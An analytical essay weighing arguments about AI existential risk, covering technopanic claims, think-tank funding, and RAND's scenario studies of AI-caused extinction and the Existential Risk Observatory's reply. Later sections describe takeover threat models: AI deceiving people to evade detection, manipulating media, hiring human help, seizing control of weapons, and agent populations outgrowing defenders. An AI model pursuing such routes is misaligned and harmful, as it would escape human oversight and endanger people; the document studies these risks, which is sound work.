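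Lewis's main example of a scare that leads to bad policy is the fear of mass unemployment. He traces it to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and says that automation has always created more jobs than it destroyed. According to Lewis, the economist John Maynard Keynes noted in 1930 that such fears had proved wrong every time. Keynes was less reassuring than that, since he warned of a "new disease" called technological unemployment, although he expected it to be temporary.

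Lewis asks why people warn that AI is dangerous, but does not examine their case. He writes that the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not". He suggests that nuclear weapons led the public to expect doom from science, that events such as the 2008 financial crisis destroyed Americans' faith in their ability to manage change, and that the internet rewards frightening stories. These influences could explain why people believe a false warning, but they would also help a true one spread.

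So his argument depends on the list, and some entries don't belong on it. The zombie apocalypse was never a forecast. The energy crisis did happen, when oil prices roughly quadrupled within months in 1973 and 1974.

### How a technopanic spreads

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) give a fuller account of how alarm spreads. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, Adam Thierer works at R Street, and Taylor Barkley works at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology. They define a technopanic as an intense reaction to a new technology among the public, politicians and academics. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to people who exaggerate threats to frighten others into extreme measures.

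In their account, the panic built over about a year. In June 2022 a Google engineer said one of the company's language models was sentient. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The turning point came in February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. The two open letters on existential risk followed that spring.

News outlets then competed to run the most alarming story, because such stories sell. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Politicians responded to the coverage. Ian Hogarth wrote a widely read newspaper column about "God-like AI" in April 2023, and by June the British government had put him in charge of its AI taskforce. By April 2024, US state legislators had introduced nearly 600 bills on AI.

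The evidence on public opinion is weaker than it looks. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call a Monmouth University poll perhaps the most insightful. It found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. But Monmouth published the 2023 poll on 15 February, the day before the column about Microsoft's chatbot and weeks before either open letter, so the increase was not caused by the part of the panic that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues consider decisive.

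Their claims about the first letter are better supported. The researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories and found that most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter described. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what experts believe.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list signs of a technopanic, including religious language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping regulation. Some of their examples fit well, such as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel writing that panic was necessary and suggesting that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. But they also include Max Tegmark's remark that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it was competent and had the wrong goals, rather than because it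 was evil. That remark only summarises the misalignment argument. And if calling for sweeping regulation is a symptom, anyone who thinks the danger is large and proposes a proportionate response will seem to be panicking.

They expected the alarm to fade. They reprint a chart by the Center for Data Innovation in which fear of a technology rises, then declines as people get used to it. Events matched the chart for a while, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 policymakers had largely moved on. But the alarm returned in September 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain this very well, because this time the alarm started with company insiders and followed real incidents. If this counts as a second panic cycle, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

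### What a record of survival can show

One of the warnings that Lewis calls false alarms was close to being right. In 2019 a pundit warned of a coming pandemic that would kill tens of millions, and Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed seven million over three years. That is roughly the number of Covid deaths that countries reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). Many countries tested few people or did not register all deaths, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths from any cause beyond what would be expected from previous years.

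The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. A study in *The Lancet* estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. These totals include some people who died because hospitals were full, but they are still at least about twice Lewis's number. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the pundit's figure was too high by between about a tenth and a third for those two years, and people continued to die of Covid afterwards. Most forecasters would probably be satisfied with an error of that size.

 

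People prevented other predicted disasters. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is recovering. The forecast famines were also partly prevented. In the 1960s plant breeders and governments, many of them afraid of famine, spread new high-yield crops, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

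Alarm can also do harm. Some people who predicted famine wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, which would have caused many deaths. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where fear of the bomb turned into fear of reactors. They argue that closing reactors causes more deaths than it prevents. Their other example, the panic over electricity, is weaker. They suggest that restrictions would have done great damage, but New York imposed some and still got electric light. After a lineman died on live wires above a Manhattan street in 1889, the city cut down dangerous overhead lines and made companies bury their cables.

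Extinction poses a further problem for the historical argument, because nobody survives to record it. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each invented ten dangerous technologies, and each invention carried a 1% chance of extinction, about 904 planets would survive all ten. If the chance were 10%, about 349 would. Historians on every surviving planet could truthfully write that all ten alarms came to nothing, even where the risk had been ten times higher. Some philosophers reply that survival is still mild evidence of having been on a safer planet, but historians couldn't tell from their records alone which risk their planet had faced.

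Even without this problem, a short record of false alarms can't justify near-certainty that the next one will be false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating from few cases, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next alarm will be real after n false ones. That is about 4.5% after 20 false alarms, and it takes about 100 to reach 1%. The formula assumes no other knowledge, so someone with good independent reasons to think extinction unlikely could start much lower, but their estimate would then rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the record.

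The historical record is more informative about smaller catastrophes than about extinction, because smaller catastrophes leave survivors who can record them. Many experts also made confident, testable predictions about famine and overpopulation that proved badly wrong. This is a fair reason to distrust anyone who gives a precise date for an AI catastrophe.

Lewis makes one exception to his list. He accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, and calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built with that potential. He counts a war as existential if it kills hundreds of millions of people and destroys entire economies, which would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one in the stricter sense. In 1933, when no such technology had been built, a reader who applied Lewis's method would have sided with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who that year dismissed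 the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

Lewis adds that governments reduced the danger by dismantling weapons, since a catastrophe would take "many hundreds" of them. Here too, people made a harm less likely by acting on a warning, although disarmament is incomplete and about 12,000 warheads remain.

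Weiss-Blatt and colleagues draw a better lesson from the same history. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the end of the century unless a single world government held all the major weapons. The danger was real, but he was wrong about the deadline and probably about the remedy. They infer that if countries have managed nuclear weapons "to date" without a world government, they should find it easier to manage AI, which isn't a weapon. However, those countries relied on treaties and inspections as well as luck. Russell's mistake is still a good reason to examine a proposed remedy separately from the danger.

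### Who gains from the warnings?

Weiss-Blatt sorts the people who spread AI panic into two groups. Those in "AI Panic Marketing" advertise a product by stressing how powerful and frightening it is, while those in "Panic-as-a-Business" raise money to prevent the catastrophe they predict. As an example of the first, she and her colleagues cite a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's worried employees, published the day the company launched a new chatbot. AlgorithmWatch, which has little in common with a free-market institute, published a "Taxonomy of AI Panic Facilitators" in July 2023 and credited Weiss-Blatt as its inspiration.

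Critics still make this charge. In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story on the public, a result he calls "narrative capture". But he also thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, which is a different accusation from cynical marketing.

Some of the people giving warnings have lost money by doing so. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, nevertheless calls the resignation part of an organised media campaign, and says that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he took either of his industry jobs. If so, the public story of a programmer who suddenly became afraid was misleading,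 but Coxon was also afraid before he earned a salary in the industry, and Goertzel thinks his fear was sincere.

Anthropic's own warnings are harder to interpret. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that its filing included apocalyptic warnings about AI. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, so the filing is weak evidence that the warnings were either sincere or meant to promote the company.

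The third supposed motive is favourable regulation. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, so they might welcome public fear that leads to such rules. The political spending fits this only in part. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. One of the largest of these groups, Leading the Future, set out to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman's colleague Sam Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It would be odd for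 OpenAI's leaders to spread fear in order to get regulation while one of them funded a group that opposed it.

The theory fits restrictions on chip exports better. Citing national security, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions, which also hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

### Who pays the institutes?

The best-documented money on the proponents' side comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October, as well as gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million. The five gifts total $29.5 million, all for RAND's president,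 Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion.

The foundation's gifts are a small part of RAND's budget. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year and lists government agencies first among its sponsors. But the foundation classifies the gifts as funding for work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and they probably matter a great deal to the staff who study that subject.

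Matheny previously founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave that centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) revealed that the foundation also paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Bordelon they feared this would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

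Senator Ted Cruz cited these connections in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He accused RAND of having an "outsized role" in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he said protected established companies. RAND had admitted helping, but said it gave initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz made two mistakes that exaggerated the conflict of interest. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, and he wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Matheny had left the trust in December 2023.

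Moskovitz did have a financial tie to Anthropic, however, because he invested in its first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The charity, rather than Moskovitz personally, then had a financial interest in the company's success.

Campaign groups depend on such donors more heavily than RAND does. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety in 2022, the year before the centre issued its statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. By Weiss-Blatt's count, philanthropists have given more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it rejects the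 charge of doom-mongering, and that AI has both enormous potential and "unprecedented risks".

Sceptical institutes have corporate donors. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about 60 contributors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the chip-maker Nvidia. All six make money from AI and could lose revenue if governments restricted it. The list also includes Anthropic, whose staff issued the most prominent warnings of 2026.

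Amazon and Google's charitable arm also give to Brookings, each contributing between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025 (Brookings, 2026). The July 2025 commentary that disclosed Meta's funding relies on Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and credits him with probably the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence, which he thought could take decades. That reliance might suggest Meta's influence, but Brookings also cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. The commentary's advice to concentrate on more urgent harms does not obviously serve Meta's interests either, since rules about those harms would affect the company sooner.

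The Abundance Institute appears alongside Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. The list shows that they support the same policy, but not whether any of them funds another.

### What funding can show

A donor and an institute may agree because the donor changed what the institute says or because the donor chose an institute that already shared its views. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who agree with them, and Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift to RAND partly because it admired Matheny's earlier work. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the institute held the opinion before it received the money. Even if it did, the money pays for more papers and staff on one side, so the number of institutes that share a view is poor evidence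 for it.

The weight a funded institute's opinion deserves depends on what the institute would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is equally likely to be small or large. An independent analyst would call it small 80% of the time if it is small and 20% of the time if it is large. Hearing that analyst call the risk small should raise the reader's confidence that it is small from 50% to 80%. If a funded institute would call the risk small 95% of the time when it is small and 90% of the time when it is large, the same verdict from the institute should raise the reader's confidence only to about 51%. Even a bias this strong does not make the verdict evidence that the risk is large.

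It is also often unclear which way funding sways a group's position. Weiss-Blatt thinks philanthropic funding makes safety groups exaggerate the danger. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, worries about nearly the opposite, that the movement behind much of this funding has grown too close to AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives him some support, reporting that the next wave of safety funding depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A group that expects such money has a reason to warn about AI but also a reason not to want the companies shut down.

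A think tank's funding matters little for claims that readers can check themselves. Lewis's Covid figure is too low and the Monmouth poll came out before the open letters, regardless of who funds CSIS or R Street. Funding matters most for judgements that outsiders have to take on trust, such as a probability of extinction with no published reasoning. When there is a conflict of interest, the most persuasive findings are those that would disappoint the donor. RAND's research on extinction is one place to look for such findings, because anyone suspicious of its grants would expect it to conclude that AI could easily kill everyone.

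## Could AI kill everyone? RAND's scenario studies

RAND has studied this danger twice. Its 2024 assessment for the US government found too little evidence to say how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a smaller study in May 2025, RAND tried to show that AI could not kill everyone, but found one scenario that nearly proved the opposite. Neither result fits the suspicion that grants led RAND to raise alarm about AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, advised on the 2024 assessment, but its chapter on AI is sceptical.

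### The evidence for each threat

In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could end or badly damage human civilisation within 30 years. The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They rated the quality of the evidence as well as the danger, and the ratings for four of the threats differ widely:

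| Threat | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions, among other things | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record of past impacts; astronomical observations |
| Pandemic | Human behaviour makes pandemics more likely, while science could make them less severe | Strong for an increase in natural pandemics; little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
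| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable, but better studied than those of many other threats |

The asteroid figure implies a chance of about one in 330,000 over the next 30 years. Astronomers can defend that number because craters record past impacts and telescopes can track objects that might hit Earth. For nuclear war, physicists know what the weapons do, but nobody knows how likely leaders are to use them. AI has no record of past catastrophes and no well-understood mechanism for causing one.

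The threat from engineered diseases has almost as little evidence behind it as the threat from AI. This weakens ITIF's 2023 argument that pandemics are a real danger and AI a speculative one. Natural pandemics have a long record, but engineered ones, which worry people most in connection with AI, have hardly any, and governments prepare for them anyway.

Willis and colleagues consider AI fundamentally different from the other five threats because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to pouring petrol on a fire. For instance, a faulty warning system could convince a leader that enemy missiles were coming, or a system designed to raise farm output could speed up deforestation because it was given no reason to value forests. Neither example requires superintelligence. They still found inadequate evidence that such effects would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

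They discuss an AI takeover separately and more dismissively. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable, find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and describe hypotheses about it as thought exercises in philosophical circles. The footnote to the 30-year claim cites only two works, one on AI consciousness and one on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real. The first is irrelevant because the misalignment argument doesn't require a conscious machine. The second is relevant to whether dangerous abilities might appear without warning, but it can't support a claim about the next three decades.

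The description of takeover as a thought exercise has also aged badly since the escapes of summer 2026, which gave investigators something to study.

### Why RAND gave no probability

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Willis and colleagues decided not to base their assessment on such numbers, partly because they had too little evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists don't fully understand the processes that could cause abrupt climate change. The researchers gave figures where they had data, such as a chance of about one in 15,000 per year for a supereruption. For very new risks, they doubted that even a careful procedure for questioning experts would produce reliable numbers.

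They describe AI risk as deeply uncertain, a technical term meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to assign to them, or how to value the possible outcomes. A gambler with a loaded die faces much less uncertainty, because he knows that there are six faces and what each one pays, even though he doesn't know the odds.

The researchers also thought that a single scale for such different threats "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they traced each threat as a chain of events, asking what could set it off, what would follow and where people could intervene. This method shows which links are well understood, and a planner can use it without settling how likely the whole chain is.

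A probability alone doesn't show how much its author knows. Someone might give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and an unknown tennis player a 50% chance of beating another. A single fact about the players could move the second estimate to 90%, but only the toss itself will change the first. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. He still recommends tools for quantifying uncertainty, but ones that don't involve asking experts for probabilities.

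RAND's refusal to rank the threats is defensible, but a department with six threats and one budget has to rank them somehow, and if the analysts won't do it, someone less informed will. The researchers did make some judgements of likelihood. They wrote that AI was about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people were, "which seems high as it is". In the text they call the uncertainty too large to determine how AI risk will change over the next decade, but in a table they list the risk as increasing.

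The phrase "no compelling evidence" is the most misleading, because it sounds like a claim of low probability. A footnote elsewhere in the assessment warns that "low confidence is not a proxy for low probability". The chapter on AI would have been clearer if it had repeated that warning next to the claim about takeover.

For AI, the researchers marked response and recovery as not applicable, because the routes to catastrophe were too poorly defined. This is hard to reconcile with their view that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse. A plan for restoring the power grid would be useful whether a person or an AI system had caused the outage.

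### Could AI succeed if it tried?

RAND's second study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the missing evidence differently, by looking for a single convincing way that AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

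One good counterexample would refute that hypothesis, so the team looked for one in nuclear war, disease and the heating of the atmosphere. They counted only extinction in the strict sense. By Vermeer's account, the three researchers analysed how AI might exploit each threat and what obstacles it would face. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the work a set of simulations, which makes it sound more elaborate than it was.

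They also decided to study whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. This was sensible because it let the team work without taking a side in the unresolved debate over whether AI systems will seek power. The findings also apply to misuse, since a weapon that can't kill everyone can't do so when a terrorist uses it either. But the study can't produce an overall probability of extinction, because that also depends on whether an AI or a person would try to cause it.

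#### Nuclear war

The team considered three ways that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could build AI into its decisions about them. AI could deceive leaders with propaganda about an adversary or false technical data. Or it could gain control of the weapons without authorisation. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if the world's entire nuclear arsenal were used, so which of the three happened would hardly affect the risk of extinction.

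Scientific American reports why Vermeer thinks the world's warheads are not enough to kill everyone: people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, the fallout could not contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The first two reasons are straightforward limits on the weapons, but the third is weaker, because a smaller disaster than the dinosaurs' could still kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, notes that cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

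RAND's two studies also disagree about whether a nuclear war could cause human extinction. The 2024 assessment says it could, through severe ecological damage, whereas the 2025 study found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The 2025 study examined extinction specifically, so its answer probably deserves more weight. But both conclusions depend on the indirect effects of a nuclear war, which the 2024 assessment calls less predictable than the direct ones.

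#### Disease

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of killing everyone with a hypothetical disease that is 99.99% lethal. It would leave one person in 10,000 alive. If it infected all 8 billion people, the number of survivors would be:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.999% of people would still leave 80,000 survivors. It would have to kill all but about one person in a million, leaving 8,000, to approach his minimum.

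The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the disease reaches everyone, since some communities would shut themselves off. But it is too optimistic in another way, because the 800,000 survivors would be scattered across the world. A city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and a village of 500 would probably have none. The survivors would have to find one another and grow food without much of the technology they had relied on. In passages that The Sociable quotes, RAND's researchers write that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one.

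The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle it found for an attacker was reaching communities that had isolated themselves. It also acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods, so that each would not need to be as deadly on its own. Experiments are needed to test whether AI makes biological attacks easier, and RAND has run some.

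#### Heating the atmosphere

Ordinary climate change did not meet the team's standard, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to new areas, even as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team concluded that someone who secretly released enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

This scenario was the closest the study came to a counterexample. The researchers called it "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They stopped short of calling the hypothesis false because it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. The danger comes from the gases, and a determined group of people might create it without AI. The hypothesis seems to survive largely because it includes the word "conclusively".

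In the article, Vermeer sums up the three cases by saying that it would be very hard, though not completely impossible, for AI to kill everyone. This is fair, but it makes the results sound more reassuring than they were. Of three attempts to find a route to extinction, one failed, one was inconclusive and one found a route with no obvious role for AI.

### Four necessary capabilities

The study identified four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction in any of these ways:

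1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. They also thought someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The list is the most useful part of the study, because for each item, either researchers can test for it or governments can make it harder to achieve.

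The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet. A pandemic that killed most people would also kill the engineers who run power stations and data centres, and according to the study, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. The AI would still have to pursue the survivors. Richards and colleagues had pointed out this dependence on human workers in 2023.

Proponents of the catastrophe arguments would dispute the first requirement, since an AI system might make the planet unlivable as a side effect, much as the builders in Soares's analogy destroy an ants' nest. RAND's researchers have a reasonable answer for the scenarios they studied, which would all require deliberate and concealed effort over a long period, including hunting down isolated communities. But that answer does not cover a world in which AI systems already run most of industry and alter the environment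 for their own purposes, as people have altered the habitats of other species.

The list also overstates what AI would need to be capable of in cases of misuse. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo would supply the objective, and its members could do the physical work and deceive people, so AI would have to contribute only what the cult lacked. The fourth requirement would still apply to the final stage, because the members would either die with everyone else or have to survive their own attack.

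Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring. These measures lower the risk of extinction from any cause, so their value does not depend on whether he is right about AI.

### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that warns about threats to human survival, published a reply the following month. It mainly objected that RAND had studied the wrong event. It argued that those who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing everyone in the territory they want.

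Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory puts the death toll at 1,150 in a country of 9 million, or about one person in 7,800. A disease that killed the same share of the world's population would cause about a million deaths, a small fraction of the Covid toll.

The ratio leaves out most of what made the surrender possible. The German army had already invaded, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in five days of fighting. Including them still leaves the death toll well under a tenth of one per cent of the population. More importantly, Germany had troops to occupy the country afterwards, and an AI system would need some equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. An AI system would face the same difficulty unless it controlled the whole world.

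On the question of troops, the Observatory suggests that an AI system might use the media to manipulate what people believe so that they never resist, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it needs. It also argues that a system in full control would have no reason to hurry, because it could cause extinction later by any means it chose. The Observatory therefore places the real threshold at loss of control, which is much lower than the one RAND examined.

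In the discussion that followed, one critic accused the Observatory of changing the question. He wrote that RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and that losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The Observatory's side replied that control does make killing easier, because whoever has it can order one part of a population to kill another. It cited historical genocides as proof that this doesn't require advanced technology.

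RAND and the Observatory are both partly right. RAND's researchers answered the question they set themselves, and faulting them for not answering another is unfair. But an irreversible loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, so the study does not address most of the existential risk. The Observatory's genocide argument is less persuasive. People have often survived genocides by escaping to places the killers did not control, which supports RAND's point about how widely humans are scattered. The comparison supports the Observatory only if the AI system has left people nowhere to escape to, and the Observatory's reply does not explain how a system would do that.

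The Observatory also found more to worry about in the full study than in Vermeer's article. By its reading, the researchers regarded two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, and ruled them out as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The Observatory found this "hardly comforting", and Vermeer himself calls an AI-initiated nuclear war cataclysmic.

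Another participant suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. This is a good question because it moves the conversation away from extinction, the hardest outcome to bring about. RAND would presumably answer several billion.

### What three scenarios can prove

The Observatory also criticized RAND's method, because RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases. In effect, the Observatory said, the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

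This is logically correct. The hypothesis covered every possible scenario, so one counterexample could refute it, but no number of scenarios in which humanity survives could prove it, and the study examined only three. A similar team in 1925 could have studied disease as a weapon but said little of use about the other two threats, because nobody had built a nuclear weapon and industry was not yet producing the gases in quantity. AI that speeds up scientific research would presumably add new threats faster than people did over the past century.

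The critic who objected to the shifting goalposts also argued that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, so the Observatory should begin by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. Another reader also asked for a concrete example. There are good reasons not to publish a workable plan for killing everyone, but the Observatory could have described a neglected type of threat in general terms. Its suggestions about manipulation and hired help explain how AI might gain power, but not how it would then kill everyone.

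RAND's conclusions are strongest where they rest on physical limits. However intelligent an AI system is, it can't launch more warheads than exist or make each one cover more ground. It could build more, but that would take time and require mines and factories that people might notice. RAND's conclusions are weaker where they depend on what people would do, such as whether they would uncover a hidden programme, because a much more capable opponent could make a large difference there.

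Scenario studies are therefore better at finding weak points than at estimating risk. The warming scenario identified a danger that most people who worry about AI had ignored, and an obvious way to respond, by monitoring production of the gases. That finding is valuable even if AI never causes such warming. The nuclear analysis gives a reason to worry less about extinction from an AI-triggered nuclear war, but not to worry much less about the war itself.

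The Observatory conceded that its account was speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it, which it called a frustrating property of the whole subject. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), subtitled *Invisible to Science?*, explains part of the problem. The most direct way to learn whether a very powerful system would be dangerous is to build one, which creates the risk that the researchers want to measure. The paper therefore examines what features theoretical models would need to be useful for evaluating the main arguments. It assumes an AI that can pursue its goals with unlimited skill and takes no position on whether such an AI is realistic.

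If nobody can yet test the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, the opposite claim is equally untestable. RAND's researchers chose safety as their starting hypothesis and looked for a threat. A nuclear regulator does the reverse and asks the operator to show that a reactor is safe before switching it on. Under that approach, the same thin evidence would lead to a very different verdict, so RAND's conclusion depends on its choice of starting hypothesis.

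### Harm that builds up slowly

Some RAND experts expect a different kind of catastrophe from the one in the extinction study. At an event reported in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), five experts named the AI risks that worried them most. Benjamin Boudreaux feared "incremental harms that worsen over time" rather than a sudden event. He compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives.

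The other four disagreed with him and with one another. Jeff Alstott worried that smallpox could return, because AI might give attackers the knowledge they lack. In Jonathan Welburn's worst case, the owners of capital had all the wealth and made all the decisions, though he expected humanity to get through the shock eventually. Edward Geist called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity". Nidhi Kalra worried less about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and inequality, but feared that AI would make it even harder for people to tell fact from fiction.

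Kalra then helped write the AI chapter of the 2024 assessment, and Boudreaux and Geist were also on its project team. Their different views may explain why the assessment mentions slow disempowerment as a serious consequence but dismisses takeover.

Other writers also distinguish between sudden and slow harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the sudden type decisive and the slow type accumulative. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, likens AI more to nuclear winter, the long cold that might follow a nuclear war, than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

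RAND's extinction study would not capture a slow catastrophe, which has no attacker and no single moment of failure, and could leave every person alive. Such a catastrophe could also lead to the loss of control that the Observatory fears, without an event like Rotterdam, because companies and governments would have handed over the decisions themselves. The argument for calling it existential is weaker, however, because people who lose influence gradually have many chances to reverse course before the loss becomes permanent.

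Climate scientists can support their warnings with measurements of temperature and carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed equivalent for human control over AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) tries to provide something similar, and also addresses the shortage of rigorous modelling criticised in the 2024 assessment. It draws on theoretical ecology, the mathematical study of how populations grow, compete and collapse, to derive three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. It proposes using such indicators to assess the dangers of AI applications.

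*Ecology of AI Agents*, a separate paper from October 2026, treats AI agents, systems that act on their own to complete tasks, as a population. Successful attempts bring in resources to run more agents, while defenders remove some agents. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough to more than replace itself. If they collaborate, their chance of success also depends on how many there are.

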